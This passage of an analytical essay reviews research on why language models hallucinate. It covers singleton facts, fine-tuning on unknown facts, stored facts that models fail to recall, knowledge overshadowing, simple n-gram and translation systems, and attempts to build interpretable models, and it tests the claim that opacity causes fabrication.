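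These experiments are out of date as a measure of what models can do. Extrapolating from BLOOM, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need over 10^18 parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. Their trend line came from a single generation of models, and later models are considerably better at recalling obscure facts. On SimpleQA, the set of factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used in their 2026 experiment, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71 per cent correctly, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 49 per cent correctly. Even so, the scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro answered 28 per cent wrongly and Grok 4 answered 47 per cent wrongly. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on finding documents for questions about rarely mentioned subjects, still describes such questions as a significant challenge for language models.

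Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied when in training false answers begin, which document counts can't show. In *How do language models learn facts?*, they trained small transformers on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birth date, a birthplace and an employer, and no attribute provided any clue to another. The models quickly learned the overall statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. They then stopped improving for a while, and this plateau lasted longer when there were more people. The models began to associate particular people with particular attributes only after the plateau.

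The researchers also tested the models on names that had never appeared in training. The best prediction for such a name is the overall distribution of birthplaces or employers. But as soon as the models began learning about the people in their training data, they also began making confident, wrong predictions about the unseen names.

This result goes beyond the singleton theorem. A calibrated model with no information about somebody's birthday would spread its probability over the whole year, but these models favoured specific wrong values. A likely reason is that the same people kept recurring in the training data, so training never penalised overconfidence about a new name. A corpus full of one-off obituaries would penalise it to some extent. The models were still less confident about people absent from the training data than about people in it, a difference that Zucchet and colleagues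 could detect across the population.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training includes a form of *fine-tuning* that uses instructions paired with good responses, which may contain facts that the base model never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the effect of training on such facts in PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked the model each question many times, using ten different sets of example questions, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

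The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and for as long as it hadn't learned them they did little harm. Once it did learn them, it got worse at other questions, and a simple linear formula fits the results:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3·(share of examples that are known and learned) − 8.3·(share that are unknown and learned)

So the unknown facts lowered the score by about as much as the known ones raised it. The damage was worst in a copy trained only on unknown facts until it could reproduce all of them. This copy scored 55.8 per cent on questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly, compared with 95.6 per cent when the researchers stopped the training early.

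A gap in the data can't directly explain those errors, because the base model had the right answers. Gekhman and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning taught the model a general behaviour of producing answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. In support of this, they found that the harm spread between unrelated topics. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could increase errors about who founded a company.

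When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new people. A very simple network reproduced the main pattern, which suggests that the new associations corrupted the stored ones.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations against each other in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first confirmed, in the open models Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, that learning unknown facts reduced accuracy on known ones, by about 15 percentage points in their main experiment. They then taught Qwen which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points after a million facts about places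 with realistic names, but it never fell by more than 4 points when the names were codes.

The codes should have done similar damage if the model were only learning to answer without knowledge or running out of storage. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones when the model represents their subjects in similar ways. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece can push the answer for Milan towards Greece. They reduced the loss to about 2 points by penalising the model whenever its output probabilities drifted from those of an earlier copy. But their test of invented names covered only places and countries, so the general behaviour Gekhman and colleagues proposed may still contribute when errors spread between topics.

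This gives some support to Marcus's complaint about storage, since a database can add a row for Bergadena without changing the row for Milan. But the interference occurs whether or not anyone understands it. Kaplan and colleagues could measure how similar the representations were before fine-tuning began, and the more similar they were, the greater the damage.

Training can easily change what a model outputs when it lacks a fact. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) showed this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the model spread its guesses evenly on other unfamiliar questions after fine-tuning. When those answers were always B or C, it guessed B or C.

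Kang and colleagues explain a model's answer to an unfamiliar question as an "intelligent blind guess". When a model can't find any pattern linking a set of training questions to their answers, it can still reduce its loss by learning which answers are common in that set. It then gives those common answers whenever a question is unfamiliar.

They could therefore make the fallback harmless by labelling the unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know". The model then abstained more often as new questions became less familiar. When they instead scattered the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, abstention no longer tracked familiarity. In further experiments, the reward for abstaining also determined whether the model guessed.

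Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on PaLM 2-S. When half of the fine-tuning examples were unknown, the ordinary version answered every test question and got 43 per cent right. The relabelled version answered 58.7 per cent of the questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Relabelling therefore cut wrong answers from 57 per cent of all questions to about 22 per cent, but also cut correct answers from 43 per cent to about 36 per cent.

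These results are strong evidence that opacity is not the root cause. Two copies of Llama 2 with the same architecture and the same gaps in their knowledge are equally hard to interpret, yet one invents answers while the other abstains. The results also qualify the data explanation. A missing fact can lead to a hallucination, but training affects whether it does.

### Where the theory stops

Real training text also contains errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to push error rates above their bounds. Post-training makes models repeat fewer of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Removing the errors from the text would not affect the singleton problem.

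The theorems apply most directly to base models. Post-training has objectives other than matching a distribution, so it can make δ so large that the bounds no longer imply any errors. The theorems therefore can't show that a finished chatbot has to hallucinate. Why developers don't simply train chatbots to abstain is a question about incentives, and one answer is that chatbots are scored in ways that reward guessing.

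The singleton theorem also covers only arbitrary facts. Country capitals appear repeatedly in the training data, so their singleton rate is zero and the theorem implies nothing about them. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get them wrong. Models have, however, been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though few references should appear only once, since authors publicise their work on web pages, CVs and publication servers. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a minimum hallucination rate and not a maximum, but it must have another cause. Kalai and colleagues suggest that networks may represent references poorly, and observe that a database of titles would be more reliable. Harry Shearer's nationality, another easily found fact, is a similar case.

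### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove the much stronger claim that every computable language model must hallucinate. They imagine a world in which a function f gives the one correct output for every input. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

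Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some class, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answer to s₀ as anything other than what h₀ outputs, the correct answer to s₁ as anything other than what h₁ outputs, and so on down the list. Every model is then wrong about at least one input. A variation on the argument makes every model wrong about infinitely many inputs.

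The argument is valid, but it defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models, whereas a real fact such as Kalai's birthday does not depend on any model. The proof also places no limit on the number or length of the inputs, so a model could correctly answer every question people will ever ask and still count as hallucinating because it fails on a string nobody will type. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that hallucination is inevitable but deny that this explains the problems people have with language models in practice.

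Kalai and colleagues reply with an easily built machine that contains a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is accurate, the machine never outputs a falsehood. Xu and colleagues count abstentions as hallucinations, so by their definition it hallucinates on almost every input. The machine is completely transparent, so opacity can't be what makes hallucination inevitable in their sense.

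## Errors on facts the model already holds

When a model gets an easily found fact wrong, such as Harry Shearer's nationality, it either never learned the fact from its training text or learned it but failed to produce it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires further evidence from the training text or the model.

### Searching the training text

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models on nine tasks, then searched pretraining data for the source of some of the errors. They classified an error as type A if the correct fact was in the data. In type B, the data contained a wrong fact or one that misleads out of context. In type C, the data contained neither the correct fact nor a wrong or misleading one. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date, but the classification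 is still of some use for understanding causes.

The mix of types depended on the task. When models wrote Python programs, they sometimes imported software packages that the official index doesn't list. Between 38 per cent (for the open model OLMo) and 72 per cent (for Llama 3 70B) of these package names appeared in the training text, which makes them type B. Some, for example, were names of files in one person's project, and others were names of packages no longer in use. The samples were small, with 73 names for OLMo and 29 for Llama 3 70B.

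Errors about where US senators went to college, by contrast, were type A, because the corpus often contained a Wikipedia article with the right college. The models also described "famous meetings" between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. The two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the training text offered little basis for the story.

Of the models whose errors Ravichander and colleagues traced, only OLMo has public training data. For the others, they searched large web corpora as stand-ins. Finding a fact in a corpus doesn't prove that the model learned it, which can only be shown by testing the model itself.

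### Changing the prompt around the question

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked a model each trivia question six times, once taking the most probable token at every step and five times sampling tokens at random. They classed the model as ignorant of the fact if the right answer never appeared, and as knowing it if the right answer appeared all six times. They excluded questions that the model answered correctly between one and five times.

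The researchers then asked the well-known questions again with different text in front. This text ranged from a mild instruction to "Generate answers that are entirely factual and precise", with one example, to a list of wrong answers to other questions. The three models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, got between 4 and 24 per cent of the questions wrong. Even with the mild instruction, they got 4 to 12 per cent wrong. Llama 3.1, for instance, had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after the instruction to be factual.

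Adding an instruction to be accurate regardless of the surrounding text corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of these errors, depending on the model and the prompt, but only about 1 to 3 per cent of the errors that Simhi and colleagues had attributed to ignorance. This difference is expected if a prompt can help a model use a fact it already holds but can't supply a missing one.

A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used steering to test the same division between errors on stored facts and errors on missing ones. Steering changes a model's activations but adds no facts to its weights, so it should help only when the weights already hold the fact. It reduced errors on stored facts by up to 22 per cent and errors on missing facts by less than 8 per cent. The models were highly certain of some of their errors on stored facts, as *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues,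 2025) had reported. Several methods that reduce hallucinations on average did much worse on these confident errors.

Llama answered "polar bear" to one prompt and "Arctic fox" to another, but only the prompt had changed, and the model was equally opaque both times. The three models also got mostly different facts wrong. Any two of them shared roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the facts they knew well, but of the shared facts that at least one got wrong, both got wrong only 10 to 36 per cent.

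### Answers that a model never gives

Six attempts may be too few to establish ignorance. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They used three open models of similar size to Simhi's, and they replaced the yes-or-no notion of knowing a fact with a score:

K = (number of pairs in which the correct answer ranks above the wrong one) / (number of pairs)

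Each pair contains one correct and one wrong answer to the same question. The researchers can rank the two answers externally, by the probability that the model generates each one, or internally, with a probe on the model's activations. They trained the probe on other questions.

One of the questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The example has two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. K is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer is true raises K to 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above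 all the wrong ones, so K is 1.

The probe's score was on average 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the best external score. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For more than half of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9 per cent of questions, even though the model had not generated it in any of its 1,000 samples. The six-attempt test would have classed those cases as ignorance.

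The claim here is that the model doesn't use information it holds, so the usual objection to probes, that the network may not use what they find, doesn't apply. A more serious doubt is that picking an answer from a list is easier than producing it. Many people who could not name the maker of a bus would choose correctly between two companies, and we might hesitate to say that they knew the answer.

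These results are also a small test of the repair reading of the opacity argument. The probe makes one property of the activations readable, and the researchers used it to choose among the 1,000 answers. Accuracy rose to 23.7 per cent, from 21.2 per cent when the model chose the most probable token at each step. It would have reached 32 per cent if the right answer had always been on the list. Reading the activations therefore helped a little, but much of the possible gain was lost because the model never generated the correct answers that the probe would have chosen.

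### Empty shelves or lost keys

Those experiments used small models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the title, an empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a fact it stored but can't recall.

To test for storage, they gave the model a passage of about 100 words from the article, cut off just before the answer, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question at that point. The fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To test for recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction. For example, a model should be able to say both where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The fact counted as recalled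 if the model was right more than half the time on each of the four questions.

The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They still failed the recall test on roughly a quarter to a third of all facts when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, and on 11 to 12 per cent when they reasoned first. More than 70 per cent of GPT-5.2's errors were failures to recall something it had stored. Small models had stored fewer facts. The version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters was missing 85 per cent of them, and the version with 27 billion was missing 23 per cent.

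Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, against 99.5 per cent from the most-visited fifth. But without reasoning it could recall only 63.3 per cent of the rare facts it had stored, against 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. At least for facts that have reached Wikipedia, failure to learn rare facts therefore explains much less of the problem in the largest current models than it seemed to when BLOOM failed on such facts in 2022.

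Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts when asked in the order of the original text and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the forward ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the link in both directions but could not always produce the answer when asked in reverse.

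Step-by-step reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models such as GPT-5 had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of those they had not stored. This may seem odd, because a question such as where Oasis first played requires no chain of inference. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning brings up answers that are otherwise practically unreachable. However, when a model invents a fact during its reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false.

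According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models don't by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, but reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can teach them to do it better. The paper notes that the reasoning that works need not be interpretable to people. If so, a model could hallucinate less without becoming easier to interpret.

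### What the percentages are percentages of

| Study | Evidence that the fact is available | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichander and colleagues | A search of the training text | Invented package names | 38–72% occur in the text, so the data misled the model |
| Simhi and colleagues | Six correct answers out of six | Facts that pass this test | 4–24% come out wrong under another prompt |
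| Gekhman and colleagues | A probe ranks the right answer first | All questions | 9% have such an answer that the model never gives |
| Calderon and colleagues | The model completes the source passage | GPT-5.2's errors | Over 70% concern stored facts |

None of these figures is a share of all hallucinations, and they don't contradict one another. Simhi's 4 to 24 per cent measures how often recall fails for the facts a model knows best. It leaves out facts that the model gets right three times in six, where recall probably fails more often.

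The figure of 70 per cent depends on a lenient test of storage and a strict test of recall. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once on either of two tasks, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. Borderline facts therefore tend to count as stored but not recalled. The passage before the answer may also help a model infer a fact it had not stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

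The choice of questions probably matters even more. Calderon and colleagues took every fact from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training data, so their selection excluded most of the facts a model would lack. GPT-5.2 would presumably lack many more if the questions were about the birthdays of private individuals. The study does establish that, for the largest models and encyclopedic facts, failed recall is now a bigger cause of error than missing knowledge.

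### How a false association wins

A network can produce a false answer even when it has stored the true one. One explanation is that different words in the prompt make different answers more likely, and the words with the most influence may not be the ones that matter.

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, express this with a measure of association between a trigger s, which is a set of words in the prompt that need not be adjacent, and a piece of output o:

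Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o appears, given that s is in the prompt) / P(o appears) ]

If the triggers act independently, the log-probability of an output is its log-probability in general plus the Ψ of every trigger in the prompt. Each trigger therefore multiplies the output's probability by some factor.

In one example, the text describes a successful singer, born in New York, whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits this description, while Elton John doesn't because he is English. OLMo nevertheless produced singers who were not from New York. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen.

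| | Elton John | Elvis Crespo |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in general | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Factor for "successful singer" with "El" | 100 | 5 |
| Factor for "born in New York" with "El" | 1 | 10 |
| Resulting probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Factor for "Lion King" | 10 | 1 |
| Probability with "Lion King" in the text | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 |

The network in this table has stored the link between Crespo and New York, but it still makes Elton John the more likely answer. The last two rows correspond to Sun and colleagues' observation that adding the sentence "he never watched the Lion King" raised the probability of "Elton John", although the sentence is no evidence for him. Elton John wrote songs for the film, so his name and its title often occur together.

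To find what triggers real errors, researchers repeatedly replaced random words in a prompt and looked for the words whose presence best predicted the false output. They then kept the half of the prompt that this method selected and filled the rest with other text. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the same false output came back 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 19.8 per cent for the best standard method of finding influential words.

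They also traced an error in GPT-4o, whose weights are secret. When asked to summarise a research paper from its web link, the model instead described a much more famous paper on a training method called Adam. Fragments of the link were enough to make the model bring up Adam, even when they appeared in a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. The researchers could explain the error well enough to reproduce it at will, but the model kept making it.

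For OLMo, researchers could compare the triggers with the training text. They found that the more often a false output appeared with its trigger in the training documents, the more reliably the trigger produced it, with a correlation of 0.72. This correlation can't show that those documents caused the errors, but an experiment on a related effect comes closer to showing causation.

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) described how one condition in a question can make a model overlook another. For a follow-up paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch on artificial statements that were all true by construction. Some statements combined a shared string of words with clue A and ended in answer A, while others combined the same string with clue B and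 ended in answer B. The researchers made the first kind between 2 and 100 times as common as the second and measured how often clue B led to answer A.

The error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of that ratio, so going from 5:1 to 50:1 raised it as much as going from 10:1 to 100:1. It also rose when the shared string was longer relative to the clue, and when the model was larger. Larger models can store more facts and still be more prone to this mistake.

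This problem differs from that of singletons because it depends on how common a fact is compared with its competitors. A model may pass over a fact that occurs in hundreds of documents for one that occurs in tens of thousands. When asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model answered with Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, because "machine learning" outweighed "African". Marcus similarly attributes the error about Shearer to how often "British" occurs near words for entertainers.

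The weaker clue does affect the model's predictions, but too weakly to change the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's predictions with the clue visible and with it hidden, then favoured the words that the clue had made more likely. On their own test set, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 21.6 to 49.5 per cent without retraining.

### Errors with the answer in the prompt

Failed recall can't fully explain faithfulness errors, because the model has the relevant text in its prompt. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements in news summaries by their better models. In 83 of them the model had garbled something in the article, for example by attributing an action to the wrong person, and in the other 17 it had added information from outside the article.

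Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, put 5,000 questions about films to Llama 2 7B. Each question came with a list of about 20 short statements, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001", and the list always contained the answer. For each response, they measured how much the network's attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens, concentrated on the statements that link the question directly to the answer. They also measured how closely the activations behind the answer resembled those for the supporting statements.

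Li and colleagues split the responses at the median of each measurement. When attention was spread widely, 5 per cent of answers were wrong if the resemblance was close, compared with 22.2 per cent if it was weak. On questions that required combining two statements, the error rate reached 54.4 per cent in the worst group, which had concentrated attention and weak resemblance. Li and colleagues interpret weak resemblance as a sign that the network is relying on associations in its weights instead of the list.

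The evidence for that interpretation is weaker than the percentages make it look. Individually, the two measurements correlated only weakly with error (−0.05 and 0.15), and the researchers did not intervene on either of them. The measurements separated right answers from wrong ones much less clearly on questions about tables, where more than 80 per cent of answers were wrong in all four groups. The scoring also counted any answer that didn't match the reference closely enough as a hallucination, which will include some mistakes in reasoning. Llama 2 is old, but the same pattern appeared in two newer models, Qwen3 8B and 14B.

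As with the CNN articles in the benchmark that Marcus cites, a short, accurate list that anyone could read was not always enough.

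## Readable systems compared with opaque ones

The experiment on film questions used a readable list of facts, but the network that answered from it was still opaque. A more direct test of the opacity argument is to make the model itself readable and count the false statements it produces. Some language models have always been readable because they consist only of word counts.

### A language model small enough to read

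A bigram model predicts each word from the single word before it. If the training text is two true sentences, "Ana born Lima" and "Ben born Oslo", the whole model fits in a small table.

| Previous word | Next word, with its probability |
|---|---|
| (start of sentence) | Ana 1/2, Ben 1/2 |
| Ana | born 1 |
| Ben | born 1 |
| born | Lima 1/2, Oslo 1/2 |

To write a sentence, the software draws a name, adds "born" and draws a city. Each of the four possible sentences has a probability of 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4. Two of them, "Ana born Oslo" and "Ben born Lima", are false. So half of the output is false, although the training text contained no errors and left out no facts.

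The error is easy to trace because the city depends only on the word "born", which followed both names. The list of 800 birthdays had already shown that a readable model can hallucinate about missing facts. The bigram model hallucinates even about facts that were in the data.

A trigram model uses the previous two words. In the training data, "Ana born" was followed only by "Lima", so all of this model's output is true. Its table is as readable as the bigram model's, but its error rate is zero instead of 50 per cent. The improvement depends on the wording, though. If the training sentences were "Ana was born in Lima" and "Ben was born in Oslo", the trigram model would choose the city based only on "born in", and half of its output would again be false.

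Repetition also changes the error rate. Suppose the training text contains Ana's original sentence nine times and Ben's once. The bigram model now starts sentences with "Ana" 90 per cent of the time and ends them with "Lima" 90 per cent of the time, so the false share is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Hallucination has fallen from 50 to 18 per cent, but the model contains no more information about either person, and its sentences about Ben are now wrong nine times in ten.

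### Varying the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025; final version February 2026) ran this kind of experiment at a larger scale in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They took facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They then copied each fact a random number of times and drew 10,000 training examples from the copies.

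The number of copies came from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. Its density is γ/x^(γ+1) for x ≥ 1. When γ is low, many facts have lots of copies and few appear only once in the sample. Raising γ therefore raises the singleton rate. Each bigram model then generated as many records as it had trained on, and the researchers counted the false ones.

The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that were singletons, from about 0 per cent when none were to about 50 per cent when all were. Trigram models followed the same pattern. Models that used longer stretches of text memorised more and hallucinated less, although their counts were just as easy to inspect.

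This agrees with the singleton theorem but doesn't test it tightly. For a perfectly calibrated model, a singleton rate of 100 per cent would imply a hallucination rate close to 100 per cent. The bigram models reached only half that rate. The theorem allows this because the models were miscalibrated, and became more so as the singleton rate rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the type of model and the data, so they claim only its general direction.

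They also changed the calibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed, by adding one to the count of every word pair in selected training records. Doing this for 312 records, about 6 per cent of the data, halved hallucination in some cases. Doing it for all the records had no effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Miao and Kearns then tested networks that nobody can read in this way. They fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, transformers from 2019 and 2020, on 10,000 invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. The biographies gave details such as birth date, home town, college and employer, in varied wording. As with the bigram models, the networks hallucinated less when there were fewer singletons. The networks also learned faster.

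In one run, with a singleton rate of about 28 per cent, T5-Small was trained normally for two-thirds of the time, and then 5 per cent of the examples were repeated ten times. Hallucination fell by about 40 per cent. Recall was tested separately with prompts such as a person's name followed by "'s birthday is", and accuracy stayed roughly where it had been before the repetition. Without the repetition, accuracy continued to improve slowly, but hallucination stayed high.

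The effect was smaller in GPT-2, and the timing was reversed. Repeating examples at the beginning reduced hallucination by 8 to 10 per cent, while repeating them at the end increased it. In T5, early repetition made no difference to the final hallucination rate. Repeating examples at both stages did not reduce hallucination in either model. Miao and Kearns suspect, but did not test, that the difference is related to how the models process text. T5's encoder uses the words on both sides of a position, while GPT-2 uses only those before it. Most current chatbots resemble GPT-2 in this respect, so its results are probably the better guide to them.

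The 40 per cent reduction also needs careful interpretation, because Miao and Kearns measured hallucination when the model wrote biographies freely. If training makes the model write more often about people whose details it has learned well, its hallucination rate falls even if it has learned nothing more about anyone else. The nine copies of Ana's sentence had the same effect. This would not help a user who asks about Ben, because the user has chosen the subject. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may become prone to bringing up the repeated facts.

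The results matter to the opacity argument because the same property of the data changed the error rate in both bigram models, which are readable tables of counts, and opaque transformers. Repeating some of the examples changed T5-Small's output without making the model any more readable. But the bigram models used film records and the transformers used biographies, so the experiments can't show whether a readable model or an opaque one hallucinates more on the same facts.

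### Why older systems fabricated less

According to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, modern language models hallucinate more than trigram models, even though both learn from similar text with similar objectives. Trigram models hallucinate less because they mostly produce gibberish, though the difference seems to favour the opacity argument. A hallucination has to be plausible, and a trigram model trained on ordinary prose rarely completes a plausible statement. If only one in a hundred of its sentences made a definite claim, its hallucination rate could not exceed 1 per cent, even if every claim were false.

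In the terms of the theorem, a trigram model is well calibrated for the next word but badly calibrated for whole statements, because it gives so much probability to nonsense. Its miscalibration can therefore cancel out the entire singleton rate. A modern model is good enough at prediction to spread its probability over complete, sensible statements, including many that are false. The same growth in size and training that made models fluent also made them hard to read, so the two changes went together historically. (The film records avoided this problem because their fixed format kept even a bigram model's output well formed.)

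Machine translation allows a fairer comparison, because the older systems produced usable text. A phrase-based system has a table of short phrases and their translations, with probabilities estimated from counts. It assembles a sentence from these entries, and a person can look up the entry behind each part of the output. Koehn and Knowles (2017) complained in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* that the reason for a neural system's word choice is "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values".

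Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based translation systems on one type of text and tested them on others. One test sentence, from film subtitles, was *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"). A neural system trained on software text translated it as "Switches to paused", and one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." The phrase-based system trained on medical text gave "Schaue by dich around."

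Both kinds of output are useless, but only the phrase-based output is obviously so. Koehn and Knowles worried that invented content in fluent English would mislead people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign text. The systems also differed in this way on individual words. A phrase-based system copied the unfamiliar verb *einkesselte* into its English output, while the neural system wrote that police had "stabbed" a man they had in fact closed in on.

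This is the best historical evidence for a link between opacity and hallucination, but readability does not explain it well. The phrase-based system failed visibly because it had a rule to copy words missing from its table into the translation. A reader could notice the German words without looking at the table. The difference also did not always hold. The phrase-based system trained on the Koran translated the same sentence as "And you see.", which is fluent but wrong, and the neural system trained on legal text produced the nonsense "Sughum gravecorn."

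The amount of training data also mattered a great deal. Koehn and Knowles trained English–Spanish systems on increasing amounts of text and scored them with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With about 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based system 16.4. At that size, the neural system translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama into a Spanish phrase about a coordinating body for self-determination. With all 386 million words, the neural system led 31.1 to 28.4. The neural system was hard to interpret at both sizes, but it produced fluent output unrelated to the source because it had too little training data.

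The evidence on rare words is mixed. *Pre-Translation for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) proposed running a phrase-based system first and passing its output to a neural one, partly because phrase tables handle rare words well. But Koehn and Knowles found that a neural system that splits words into pieces correctly translated 60.1 per cent of words absent from the training text, compared with 53.2 per cent for a phrase-based system. Both did worst on words that had occurred exactly once in training, where the neural system translated 52.2 per cent correctly and the phrase-based one 48.6 per cent.

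Systems that fill a fixed template from a database are a stronger example of reliability. A program that prints "The next train to [destination] leaves at [time]" has little opportunity to invent a departure. It can still be wrong if the timetable is out of date or it retrieves the wrong row. Like the encrypted table of birthdays, it avoids fabrication because its answers come from records, not because people can read them.

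### Language models designed to be readable

Templates and word counts can't do what a modern language model does, so an informative comparison would use two capable models that differ only in how readable they are. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, survey attempts to build readable models. They call a model intrinsically interpretable if its interpretable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing one of them directly changes the answer. A probe doesn't meet this standard because it only reads activations.

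Designers have tried several ways to make neural networks readable. Some build networks from mathematical functions that people can plot and inspect, or divide the computation among specialised modules. Others train a network to leave most of its connections or activations unused, as in transformers where most weights are zero, hoping that small circuits for particular tasks will emerge. Gao and colleagues warn that these designs can limit what a model can express or make it harder to train. They do not list factual accuracy among the main drawbacks or benefits.

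Another design, the concept bottleneck, has come closest to a matched test at scale. In its original form, a network converts the input into scores for concepts that people have named, then computes its answer from those scores alone. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to text generation in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They highlight concept detection, control over what the model writes and safer output as benefits, but not a reduction in false statements.

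The company Guide Labs has built a much larger model of this type, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters. As Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) explains, the model divides its internal state into about 33,000 concepts that its developers supplied, about 100,000 that it discovered in training, and a residual for whatever remains. The score for a possible next token y is a sum:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

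Here k is the part of the state made up of supplied concepts, u is the part made up of discovered concepts, and ε is the residual. W_y is the list of weights the last layer uses for token y. Each concept's contribution to the score can therefore be calculated exactly. On held-out text, the two groups of concepts together accounted for over 84 per cent of the contribution to each token.

That is far more than anyone can read off an ordinary transformer, but it falls short of complete readability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs' summary of the technical report, calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model". A large neural network still calculates the concept scores. The concepts are also topics, such as "state elections" and "Mediterranean cuisine", which could be equally active behind a true statement and a false one. Knowing that "state elections"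 contributed to a sentence therefore doesn't show whether the sentence names the right winner.

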